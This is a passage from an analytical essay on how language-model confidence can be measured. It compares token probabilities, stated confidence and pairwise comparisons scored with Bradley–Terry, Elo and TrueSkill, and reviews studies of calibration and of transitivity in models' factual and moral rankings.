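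This is a serious problem for the Minimal Assent Connection. A model that aims only to be right should answer "yes" to "Is it the case that p?" every time, whether its credence is 0.55 or 0.95, so the formula would give 1 in both cases. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, training for truthful answers gives a model beliefs, but on Wagner and Abend's, it also makes the model's token probabilities a worse guide to how strong those beliefs are. Real training doesn't push every probability to 0 or 1, so some information about strength probably survives, but nothing in the training ensures that the numbers are right.

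In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. They used multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7 points to the error. For the smaller Qwen3 model, the error rose from about 4 points to 24.

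### The same answer in different prompts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang tested how much a token-based measure of confidence depends on the surrounding text. They ran each of five open models on four sets of questions, prompting it for a guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the answer fixed and measured its token probability after different prompts, including the original prompt and one that contained little more than the question.

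The average token-based confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. The low figure is not very surprising, since a model that sees only a question may start with a full sentence instead of a bare name. But the order of the answers changed too. Kim and Kang measured how often a correct answer got a higher score than an incorrect one, where guessing would achieve 0.5. This rate was 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt, and it was higher after the original prompt in all 20 combinations. A change of prompt can therefore alter which answers a model seems more confident in, unlike a change of temperature.

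The prompt can also change which method looks best. The models' stated confidence scored 0.702 on the same test, which is higher than the score for token probabilities after the bare question but lower than their score after the original prompt. Kim and Kang traced most of the change to the prompt's instructions. Asking for only a short guess had a large effect, while moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little.

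These experiments measured the probability of the answer itself, such as "David Fincher", rather than the probability of "yes". The Minimal Assent Connection avoids some of the problems because the model doesn't have to produce the name in a particular form. But it still depends on a prompt.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a related effect with questions much closer to the Minimal Assent Connection. They showed each model a question and an answer, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, then asked whether the answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". Confidence was 15.8 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared to be the model's own. The difference was 18.1 points when the models stated a percentage, and 26.8 when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2, a closed model, showed smaller differences in the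 same direction. The researchers tried all four options for each question, so the models had not chosen most of the answers presented as their own.

This design also tests whether confidence follows the rules of probability. Only one of the four options can be correct, so average confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own.

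### When stated confidence and token probabilities disagree

If token probabilities and stated confidence both measured a model's credences, they should at least rise and fall together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 open models in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, using eight tasks with fixed options. They compared each model's stated confidence, from 0 to 10, with the token probability of the option it had picked. The average correlation across individual questions was only 0.135, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

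Part of the reason is that neither measure varies much. Many models gave nearly every answer an 8 or a 10, and instruction-tuned models often had token probabilities close to 1. With so little variation, the correlation will be low even if the two measures have a common source. But the wording of the prompt also affected them differently. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks raised the stated confidence and weakened its connection with the token probabilities.

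Other studies from 2026 also found that stated confidence matches token probabilities poorly. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 points above token-based confidence on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points above accuracy. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the token probabilities of an answer explained 4.9% of the variation in stated confidence. When the researchers had the model rate the same answers again, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63. The ratings are therefore partly repeatable, and the answer's token probabilities explain little of that consistency. Its source may lie elsewhere in the model's internal activity.

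*Oops, Wait* (2026) found an exception to this pattern in models that write out their reasoning. It compared the probabilities of words associated with correct and incorrect reasoning, and the difference correlated strongly with the models' stated confidence. This measure draws on the whole chain of reasoning, whereas the studies that found weak correlations looked at the final answer, so both findings can be true. Some token probabilities may reflect a model's confidence much better than others.

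Access to token probabilities is a smaller problem. Some services hide them, but *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) notes that closed models frequently return them, along with a list of the most likely tokens. Researchers can use that list for the yes-or-no approximation if it includes both words, but they can't use it to add up the probabilities of every form of agreement. If a service returns no probabilities, researchers can estimate them by sampling. Hiding the probabilities makes a model's credences harder to measure but doesn't affect whether it has any.

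### What a comparison would avoid

Suppose we ask a model which of two claims it is more confident in, and tell it to reply "1" or "2". The software still picks the reply using token probabilities, but Wagner and Abend's main objection doesn't apply. If the model has a credence of 0.55 in the first claim and 0.52 in the second, the correct reply is "1", and a model that aims to answer correctly should give it every time. Putting all the probability on "1" doesn't misrepresent the model's credences, because the reply only indicates which one is higher.

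However, the probability of replying "1" doesn't measure how much more confident the model is in the first claim than in the second. An ideal model would reply "1" with probability 1 whether its credence in the second claim was 0.52 or 0.05.

Comparisons also avoid distortions that affect both claims equally. If a flattering prompt raises a model's confidence in everything by the same amount, the order doesn't change. A model's confidence in four options can add up to 240% and still rank them sensibly. But the two claims have to come from the same source, since a model might favor an answer that appears to be its own over one from the user. Comparisons are less vulnerable to the bunching of stated confidence around a few values, because a model that would state 95% for both claims can still choose between them. The choice is visible even if the service hides token probabilities.

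Kim and Kang found that models stated, on average, 11 points more confidence in a correct answer when it appeared in its standard form than under an accepted alternative name. A model comparing two claims could therefore favor one merely because its wording is more familiar. Changing the prompt can also change how answers rank by token probability, so it might change which claim the model chooses. Researchers can guard against these effects by rewording both claims, swapping their positions and checking whether the choice stays the same.

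The Minimal Assent Connection discards evasive replies, which can hide a gap in a model's confidence ordering, just as a prompt that forces a choice does. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.3, "2" a probability of 0.1, and "I can't compare them" a probability of 0.6. If we discard the last reply, the model seems to favor the first claim three to one.

Asking for a comparison also doesn't settle Keeling and Street's doubt about whether there is any confidence to measure. Savage's method of offering prizes is little help because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, a language model can't receive money and may not care about it. Developers could instead reward the model during training whenever the claim it picks is true, which would favor picking the more likely claim. Without a reward like this, a model might pick the claim about the more famous subject. Researchers could test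 for this by pairing a false claim about a famous subject, such as that Sofia Coppola directed *Fight Club*, with a true claim about an obscure one that the model reliably gets right.

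## 2025: Models asked which answer they trust more

In theory, comparisons avoid several problems with token probabilities and stated numbers. In a February 2025 study, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether comparisons also work better in practice. They called their method relative confidence estimation and tried it on GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

The questions came from 14 multiple-choice datasets, 250 from each. They ranged from graduate-level science and medical exams to everyday social situations, and eight datasets covered academic subjects such as law, econometrics and abstract algebra. Once a model had answered all the questions, the researchers paired each question with others at random, showed the model each pair along with its answers, and asked, "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?"

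The researchers drew up to 15 opponents for each question, giving up to 3,750 comparisons per dataset. A set of 250 questions has 31,125 possible pairs, so each model saw at most about 12% of them. Counting wins could be misleading, because a question paired mostly with difficult ones would win more often than it would against a typical mix.

### From choices to scores

Shrivastava and colleagues tried three ways of turning the choices into scores. The Bradley–Terry model gives every question a positive score s and predicts that question i beats question j with probability

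P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If a model picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time, the odds are three to one in both cases. A's score must therefore be three times B's, and B's three times C's. Scores of 9, 3 and 1 fit. The predicted chance that A beats C is then 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. Scores of 90, 30 and 10 would give the same predictions, because only the ratios matter.

The model's choices could contradict this prediction. If it picked A over C only 60% of the time, no scores would fit all three rates, and the software would look for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. It can do this even if each pair comes up only once, because each question is compared with many others. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes a test of this method by Liusie and colleagues. Simple win rates did almost as well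 as Bradley–Terry scores when every pair was available, but Bradley–Terry did slightly better with only some of the pairs.

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, take the comparisons one at a time. Every question starts with a rating R of 1,000 points, and the expected result of a comparison is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

One equation in the paper reverses the two ratings, but the paper's algorithm has them in the correct order. The question the model picks gains 400 × (1 − P) points, where P was its expected chance of winning, and the other question loses the same number. If A beats B in their first comparison, A rises to 1,200 and B falls to 800. A's expected chance of winning their next comparison is then about 91%. If the model picks A again, A gains only 36 points and B loses 36. If it picks B, B gains 364 points and leads by 1,164 to 836.

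By then each question has won once, but B is far ahead because its win came second. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) notes that Elo ratings depend on the order of the match-ups, while Bradley–Terry scores don't. The effect is so large here because the step is 400 points. The international chess federation uses steps of 40 or less, and with a step of 20, the two questions would end up about one point apart.

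TrueSkill extends Elo by keeping two numbers for each question, an estimate of its strength and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, by more if the result is surprising or the estimate is still uncertain. The uncertainty shrinks as results come in. Shrivastava and colleagues recommend starting with TrueSkill for a new model, but for every model they tested, the average results of the three methods were within one percentage point of each other.

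### Gains over stated numbers

The study's main measure is how accurate a model would be if it could skip the questions it was least confident about. Suppose it answers four questions, and its answers, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Its accuracy is 100% on the top one and top two questions, 67% on the top three and 75% on all four, which averages about 85%. The average would be 94% if the wrong answer were ranked last and 48% if it were ranked first. A random order would give 75% on average, the same as the model's overall accuracy.

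This measure depends only on the order of the answers and on how many are right. Shrivastava and colleagues preferred it to calibration because a model that is right half the time could be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer a confidence of 0.5, which would not help find its mistakes.

The researchers compared relative confidence estimation with two other methods. In one, the model gave a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. In the other, a form of repeated sampling, the model gave an answer and a number 15 times, and a formula combined them. The table shows the averages over all 14 datasets in percent, using the best of the three scoring methods for each model.

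| Model | Stated number | Repeated sampling | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2 | 77.4 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.4 |

Comparisons beat a single stated number for all five models, by 6.1 points for Llama 3.1 405B, 1.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.5 on average. Their average advantage over repeated sampling was smaller, at 1.7 points, and would be about 0.9 without Llama. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best scoring method for each model after seeing the results. Repeated sampling can also produce a different final answer from the original, so part of the difference may reflect accuracy rather than confidence.

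Shrivastava and colleagues also report how often a right answer ranks above a wrong one. On this measure, repeated sampling did slightly better than comparisons for GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama was again the exception, scoring 0.575 with stated numbers, 0.774 with repeated sampling and 0.856 with comparisons. There is good evidence that comparisons beat a single stated number for these models, but not that they generally beat repeated sampling with the same number of model calls.

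The best method also depended on the subject. For Llama, comparisons did best on every science and technology dataset. In chemistry, they scored 75.1%, compared with 58.5% for stated numbers and 48.6% for repeated sampling. But repeated sampling did best on all three datasets of commonsense questions. Averages can hide even larger differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) collects the stated confidence of 33 newer models on 1,500 exam questions. One model's right answers got higher confidence than its wrong ones 89% of the time on applied subjects, but only 49% of the time in natural science.

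### Hidden answers and written reasoning

Shrivastava and colleagues hid GPT-4o's answers from it to find out how much a model relies on seeing them. Its score fell from 87.2% to 81.9%, 2.1 points below its score for stated numbers. They concluded that seeing the answers helps a lot, but that models still judge difficulty reasonably well without them.

However, the prompt also changed from a question about confidence to "Which question is more difficult?" A model may happen to know the answer to a question that most people find difficult, and so be confident about it. Some of the loss may therefore come from this change rather than from the missing answers.

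When asked about their own abilities, models might also mostly be judging how difficult a question is in general. Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, studied yes-or-no confidence judgments by 20 leading models on six benchmarks. If models know their own strengths, a model that is more confident than another about a question should also be more likely to get it right. Moran found only a small effect, which disappeared after controlling for a factor that all the models shared. Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only because some models tried to solve the problems before judging their confidence. If the same holds for comparisons, models that can't see their answers may all rank questions by confidence in nearly the same order. A model that can see its answers can judge those as well as the difficulty of the questions.

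Asking GPT-4o to explain its choice took more computation and didn't improve its score, which fell slightly from 87.2% to 86.8%. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. This result may not apply to newer models, which are trained to reason at length and might use the extra text to check their answers instead.

### Later tests

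All five models are now old. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) reports the closest later test, using GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. Each model had to choose between two questions and then answer both in the same reply. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini, before additional training, chose a question it got right over one it got wrong.

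| Questions | Stated number | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| School mathematics | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Trivia | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Comparisons did better on four of the six datasets, but on common misconceptions they were no better than guessing. Small differences between the methods don't mean much, because the researchers only compared questions whose answers differed in consistency under repeated sampling, and they didn't apply this filter to stated numbers. Still, the results suggest that comparisons don't always do better. The model chose the first question 55% of the time, so order had only a small effect, unlike in Lehmann and colleagues' questions about rivers and other quantities.

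One reason comparisons might help is that they can reveal differences that a coarse scale hides, and there is newer evidence for this. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses. When it scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs were tied. When it compared the two responses directly, only 3.9% were, even though the prompt allowed ties. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores were tied but one response was better, direct comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time. These judgments were about quality, but stated confidence has a similar problem. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, models gave a correct answer and another model's plausible wrong answer exactly the same confidence number in 46% of cases.

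Better numerical scales might remove some of this advantage. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, cites Dai's finding that the design of the scale affects how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in leading models, including GPT-5.2. A fair test on current models would therefore compare choices with the best available scale, not just with a request for a number from 0 to 1.

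### Why the scores are not credences

Bradley–Terry scores reflect how reliably a model separates two items, not how confident it is in either. The scores from these methods are therefore not credences, even though Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. Suppose one model has credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in its answers to A, B and C, and another has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. If both models pick A over B and B over C 75% of the time, both get scores of 9, 3 and 1.

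An ideal model always picks the answer it is more confident in, but the best-fitting ratio between the scores of A and B is then infinite. The researchers' software prevents this by penalizing extreme scores. The gap between the two scores therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty, which has nothing to do with the model's confidence.

The scores also have no fixed zero or maximum. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), which uses Elo ratings to rank chatbots, notes that only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged. As with Ann and Bob's opinions about rain, the same ordering could come from a model that assigns nearly all its answers a high probability of being right or from one that assigns nearly all of them a low probability.

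Rescaling hides this problem. It subtracts the lowest score in the set from each score and divides by the range. The question the model is least confident about therefore always gets 0, even in an easy set where every answer is correct, and the one it is most confident about always gets 1, even in a hard set where every answer is wrong.

The values in between depend on the scoring method. Bradley–Terry scores of 9, 3 and 1 for questions A, B and C become 1, 0.25 and 0. Elo ratings that make the same predictions are spaced about 191 points apart, so they become 1, 0.5 and 0. The values also depend on which other questions are in the set. If we add a question D that beats A 75% of the time, A's rescaled score falls from 1 to 0.31 with Bradley–Terry and to 0.67 with Elo, even though the model's answer to A hasn't changed.

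None of this affects the gains that Shrivastava and colleagues report, because their measures use only the order of the scores. But when they suggest uses for their method, they call relative confidences "more calibrated" than absolute ones, although they did not measure calibration.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) shows how this can go wrong. The Dunning–Kruger effect is the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their abilities. To look for it in six models, the researchers asked each model questions about 37 programming languages and had it compare its confidence on pairs of questions. They used these comparisons to calculate Elo and TrueSkill scores, which they then rescaled. They treated the model's average score as its "perceived performance" and subtracted its accuracy to measure its overconfidence.

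Suppose a strong model gets 90% of its answers right, a weak one gets 30% right, and both have rescaled scores that average 0.5. Subtracting accuracy from the average score makes the strong model look underconfident by 40 points and the weak one overconfident by 20, regardless of how confident either model is. The paper reports that stronger models may be underconfident according to their comparisons, but that could easily be a product of the method. This objection doesn't apply to the paper's finding that weaker models overestimate themselves when they state a number directly.

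### Comparing unrelated passages

In an experiment in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that comparisons did worse than direct questions at estimating how probable a claim is given a short text. One of their examples gives a probability of about 0.26 that a man is walking into a room, given that he is standing in the doorway of a building. They had hoped that comparisons would produce better estimates for use as training data.

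Two models that write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B, compared pairs of items in which a text leaves a claim open. For each pair, the model chose which claim was more probable given its text, then chose again with the order reversed. If the choice changed, the comparison counted as a draw. TrueSkill turned the results into rankings, which had correlations of 0.642 and 0.699 with human ratings. Asking the same models directly for a probability gave higher correlations, 0.687 and 0.741.

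Wang and colleagues blame the difficulty of comparing unrelated passages. A model must think through both situations, so choosing between them takes as much reasoning as estimating a probability. This seems plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Shrivastava and colleagues also paired their questions at random, and a physics question about lenses has little in common with one about friction.

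The two tasks differ in other ways that could explain the results. Shrivastava and colleagues had models compare how likely their own answers were to be right, and the models could inspect those answers. Wang and colleagues had models compare how likely two events were, which is closer to the comparisons between claims that philosophers discuss, such as whether rain is more likely than a late train.

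The two studies also measured success differently. A model does well on Shrivastava and colleagues' measures mainly by ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, and the order among the right answers doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues' correlation depends on the whole ranking, including the order of items with similar probabilities, which are hard to compare. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make the comparisons, its choices agreed with the human ratings more often as the difference between the ratings grew.

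Finally, there may have been less room for improvement. In the earlier study, models gave an answer and a number without any reasoning, and their numbers tended to bunch together. Wang and colleagues' models could reason before estimating a probability, which probably made their direct estimates better to begin with.

Wang and colleagues also tried to convert their TrueSkill results into probabilities, using a formula that makes the values for all the items add up to 1. That would suit rival answers to one question, exactly one of which is true, but claims about unrelated situations can all be probable. With 100 such claims, the formula would give an average of only 0.01. The correlations don't reveal this problem because they measure only how well the rankings match.

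### Training on ranked pairs

Comparisons were more useful to Wang and colleagues as a source of training data. They trained models to estimate probabilities from human ratings and from estimates by other models. They then added pairs for which a dataset already indicated which claim should be more probable. Some pairs consisted of two possible endings to the same passage. Others concerned a claim that became more or less likely after a new piece of information. For each pair, the training penalized the model by

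max(0, δ − (p₁ − p₂))

where p₁ is its estimate for the claim that should be more probable, p₂ is its estimate for the other, and δ is the gap that the researchers want between them. If δ is 0.1, estimates of 0.50 and 0.45 lead to a penalty of 0.05, and the same estimates the wrong way round lead to a penalty of 0.15. But 0.9 and 0.6 lead to no penalty, and neither do 0.4 and 0.1. The pairs can correct the order of the estimates without fixing their level, so the researchers kept the numerical ratings in the training as well.

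Adding ranked pairs to the training of a 14-billion-parameter model raised its accuracy at picking the right ending from 75.5% to 95.7%. A large gain was likely, because the training included endings of this kind. But the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.564 to 0.747 even on a task that had supplied no ranked pairs, judging whether an indirect reply to a question means "yes". On the dataset from the failed comparison experiment, the correlation stayed at 0.812, and on another set of texts it fell from 0.838 to 0.820.

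This success is consistent with the earlier experiment's failure. The ranked pairs came from datasets with known answers, while the earlier experiment used a model's own comparisons, which agreed with human ratings only about 76% of the time. The claims in each ranked pair were also closely related.

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to pick, from two questions, the one on which its sampled answers agreed more. This improved its later choices, but its stated confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Training it to state better numbers didn't improve its choices either. Wang and colleagues' method also uses pairs, but it avoids this problem because its penalty applies directly to the numerical estimates.

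Learning to compare can improve other behavior, however. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, trained models to judge which of two attempts at the same mathematics problem had the more trustworthy reasoning. After further training in mathematics, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 5.6 points higher than a conventionally trained one on a measure of declining to answer unanswerable questions. The measure combines the share of these questions a model declines with how often it is right to decline. Their training examples included a short analysis of both attempts and a verdict, while Steyvers and colleagues' examples contained only the name of the preferred question.

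## 2025 and 2026: Tests for a single consistent ordering

Bradley–Terry scores and Elo ratings put items in a single order even if the model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, so researchers have to examine the choices themselves to find out whether the model has one ordering. Scott's theorem assumes that an agent gives one verdict on each pair, but a language model may pick A over B in one run and B over A in the next. Researchers therefore need a standard for how much variation a single ordering allows.

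### Choices that vary between runs

The simplest test is to count circles, in which a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If a model chooses once between each pair of three items, two of the eight possible results are circles, so random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of triples on average. With more items, researchers can count how many choices they would have to reverse to get a single consistent order.

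Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, tested 12 models on comparisons of two quantities, dates and positions on a map. They estimated the smallest number of answers that would have to be reversed to give a single consistent ordering. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they used an approximation that ranks each item by how many others the model placed before it. They divided the number of reversals by half the number of answers, which makes 100% the worst possible score. On three sets of 20 dated items, DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1% and 10%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B between 60% and 67%. The score does not measure accuracy, because a model that put every date in reverse order would score 0%.

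Counting circles treats a firm choice and a near coin toss alike. Researchers can do better by asking each question many times. Let p(A, B) be the share of runs in which the model picks A over B. A lenient standard requires only that the majority choices follow one order:

If p(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A, C) ≥ 1/2.

Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter:

If p(A, B) ≥ 1/2 and p(B, C) ≥ 1/2, then p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C)).

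This condition holds in models such as Bradley–Terry because every item has a fixed score and noise affects all the scores in the same way. A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C, so it is at least as large as either, and a larger lead means winning more often.

A model might also have several orderings and draw one at random in each run. This limits the choice rates too. If A beats B in 90% of runs and B beats C in 90%, then at least 80% of runs must use an ordering that puts A above B and B above C, so A must beat C in at least 80% of runs. In general, p(A, B) + p(B, C) − p(A, C) cannot exceed 1. With three items, some mixture of orderings fits the rates if this inequality holds for every way of labeling the items.

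| A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices follow one order | Strong stochastic transitivity | Fits a mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 94% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | No | No | Yes |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | Yes | No | No |
| 90% | 90% | 10% | No | No | No |

Bradley–Terry scores of 16, 4 and 1 for A, B and C predict that a model will choose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time, and A over C 94% of the time. The first two rates would be the same but the third would be 60% if the model used the order A, B, C in 60% of runs, B, C, A in 20%, and C, A, B in 20%. If it used these three orders equally often, it would usually choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though each order is transitive. Voting theorists have long known that majority choices can form such a cycle.

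A single ordering could also produce 80%, 80% and 60%. The model might always rank A above B above C but find A and C harder to compare, so that it reverses their order in 40% of runs and the order of each other pair in 20%. A violation of strong stochastic transitivity rules out a single ordering only if noise affects every pair in the same way.

### Cities, isotopes, jokes and accidents

Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity on seven open-weight models. The four tasks were comparisons of cities, isotopes, jokes and runaway-car accidents by quantity, quality or morality, not confidence. Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. The models were given every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with random letters as labels, and had to pick one item each time.

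Even a model with one noisy ordering will occasionally violate the condition, because a limited number of runs gives only rough estimates of its choice rates. To estimate how many violations to expect, the researchers ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that predicts each choice from the difference between two items' win rates. They then simulated 1,000 sets of choices from this curve and compared the simulated violations with the observed ones. To check that different wordings or presentation orders weren't causing the violations, they repeated the analysis separately for each of the eight combinations of wording and order.

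For every model and task in the paper's results, the violations exceeded the simulated ones in all eight combinations. The results lack only Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives. The excess varied greatly. Choice rates fell short of the condition by an average of only 0.02 percentage points more than in the simulations for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities, compared with 9.2 points more for OLMo 3 7B on the car accidents. Some violations formed cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

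Chawla and colleagues think a model contains several orderings, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". Its training text comes from millions of people with different views, and different answers may reflect different views. They fitted a statistical model with up to five orderings, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores and its own share of coin-toss choices. They report an effective number of orderings, which accounts for how common each one is. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a split of 90% to 10% counts as about 1.4. The table shows the estimates for the two factual tasks.

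| Model | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 1.1 | 3.0 |

The estimate for Qwen 3.6 35B on half-lives is less reliable because the fitting procedure did not settle properly.

In the factual tasks, the orderings seem to reflect confusion about particular items more than different points of view. For example, Denver is the 19th largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranks it third in two of its orderings, which together account for 41% of its choices, and 41st in its most common ordering. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models with partial knowledge of half-lives switch between several rankings, while models with very little knowledge use a single uninformative one, so having one ordering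 is not a sign of knowledge.

To check whether the extra orderings were only fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted which item the model would choose in each. The mixture usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ordering. Its advantage was largest for half-lives and car accidents, and small or absent for cities and jokes. The estimate of 4.9 orderings for OLMo on cities therefore deserves little weight, especially since it is almost the maximum the method allows and the method became less accurate on artificial data with five orderings.

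The data also don't show which choices a model would make together in the same run, because each choice came from a separate run. They only give a choice rate for each pair. If a model drew one ordering per run, its comparisons within that run should agree with each other. Researchers could test this by asking for several comparisons in a single reply, but the model might then stick to its earlier answers only because it can see them.

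### One ordering with violations

According to the estimates, Gemma 4 31B has a single ordering on both factual tasks, yet it violates strong stochastic transitivity more than the simulations allow. The average excess is 1.1 percentage points for cities and 3.1 for half-lives, and it appears in every combination of wording and order. Chawla and colleagues do not explain how both results can be true.

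Uneven noise is probably the simplest explanation. For example, Gemma might reliably compare two isotopes of the same element but often make mistakes with isotopes of different elements, even if their half-lives differ more. It would then violate the condition despite having a single ordering. Adding more orderings would not necessarily help predict its choices, because the errors would depend on the pair being compared and not on a different ordering.

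The fitting method might also have missed some orderings. Its starting assumption favors a small number of orderings, and on artificial data it had trouble distinguishing them when many were similar. Rankings of cities that differ only in the position of Denver would be very similar. The paper also acknowledges that errors in different comparisons may be correlated, and its method can't distinguish correlated errors from a mixture of orderings.

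The paper's test assumes that the noise is independent and the same for every item. If the noise can vary between items, the paper's conclusion that no single ordering could explain the choices is too strong. The result is still useful, because the scoring methods that researchers apply to confidence comparisons make similar assumptions. Bradley–Terry scores may therefore misstate how reliably a model separates two items, even if they get the order right.

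### The same model in different prompts

A persistent mistake is evidence that a model's choices are not purely random. In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, Wolfram and Schein tested whether GPT-4o makes the same mistakes in different prompts, though they were studying its picture of the world rather than its confidence. The mistakes persisted when they changed the wording or the language, but the results were often inconsistent when they used substantially different prompts that relied on the same information.

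Chawla and colleagues' four wordings were close paraphrases, so their results can't show whether a model's ordering would stay the same if the question changed more. For example, a model might consistently rank Denver above Seattle when asked which city is larger, but give Seattle the higher population when asked for figures. Its answers would be stable within each kind of question but wouldn't reflect a single ordering. Lehmann and colleagues found conflicts of this kind for rivers and other items.

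Even a small change can matter when the question has no factual answer. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was morally worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness, or care for people's physical well-being. The researchers presented each of the 21 possible pairs of principles in both orders, using six sets of examples that ranged from the most severe to the mildest. This gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets across all five models.

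The models had to answer "1" or "2" without reasoning first. The token probabilities of these answers were read directly, so random sampling could not cause any violations. In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices followed a single order, whereas coin flips would produce one in only about 1 set in 400. But the models rarely followed the order firmly. Only 8 sets had a probability of at least 90% for every choice, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

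Only 13 of the 60 sets fit a mixture of orderings. This counts less against the parliament of thoughts than it seems to, because the test is very demanding. A model that follows one ordering almost perfectly can still fail. For example, a model fails if it picks A over B and B over C 98% of the time, and A over C 95% of the time, because 0.98 + 0.98 − 0.95 is slightly more than 1. Chawla and colleagues instead asked whether a mixture predicts choices better than one ordering does, which it could do without fitting the choices exactly.

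The effect of presentation order is more troubling. In 26 of the 30 pairs of sets that differed only in which wrong came first, the ranking of the principles or the violations changed. In one set, Grok ranked harm to people's physical well-being as the worst wrong, but after the swap it came second to last, and the rest of the ranking was almost reversed too. A simple preference for one position could cause this. If a list of pairs always mentions authority before care, and care before fairness, a model that always picks the first option will produce a transitive ranking with authority at the top. Swapping the order within every pair will then reverse the ranking. Passing a transitivity test is therefore weak evidence of an ordering unless the ordering stays the same after a swap.

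Averaging can also make an ordering look more stable than it is. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the majority test and the mixture test. Their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but the averaged rankings matched none from the separate sets. The researchers call this an artifact, though some of it may be a real tendency that position effects hide in the separate sets, since averaging over both orders cancels those effects. It may also reflect the examples, because human raters rated the physical harms worse than the disloyal acts at every level of severity.

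### Ties and flipped verdicts

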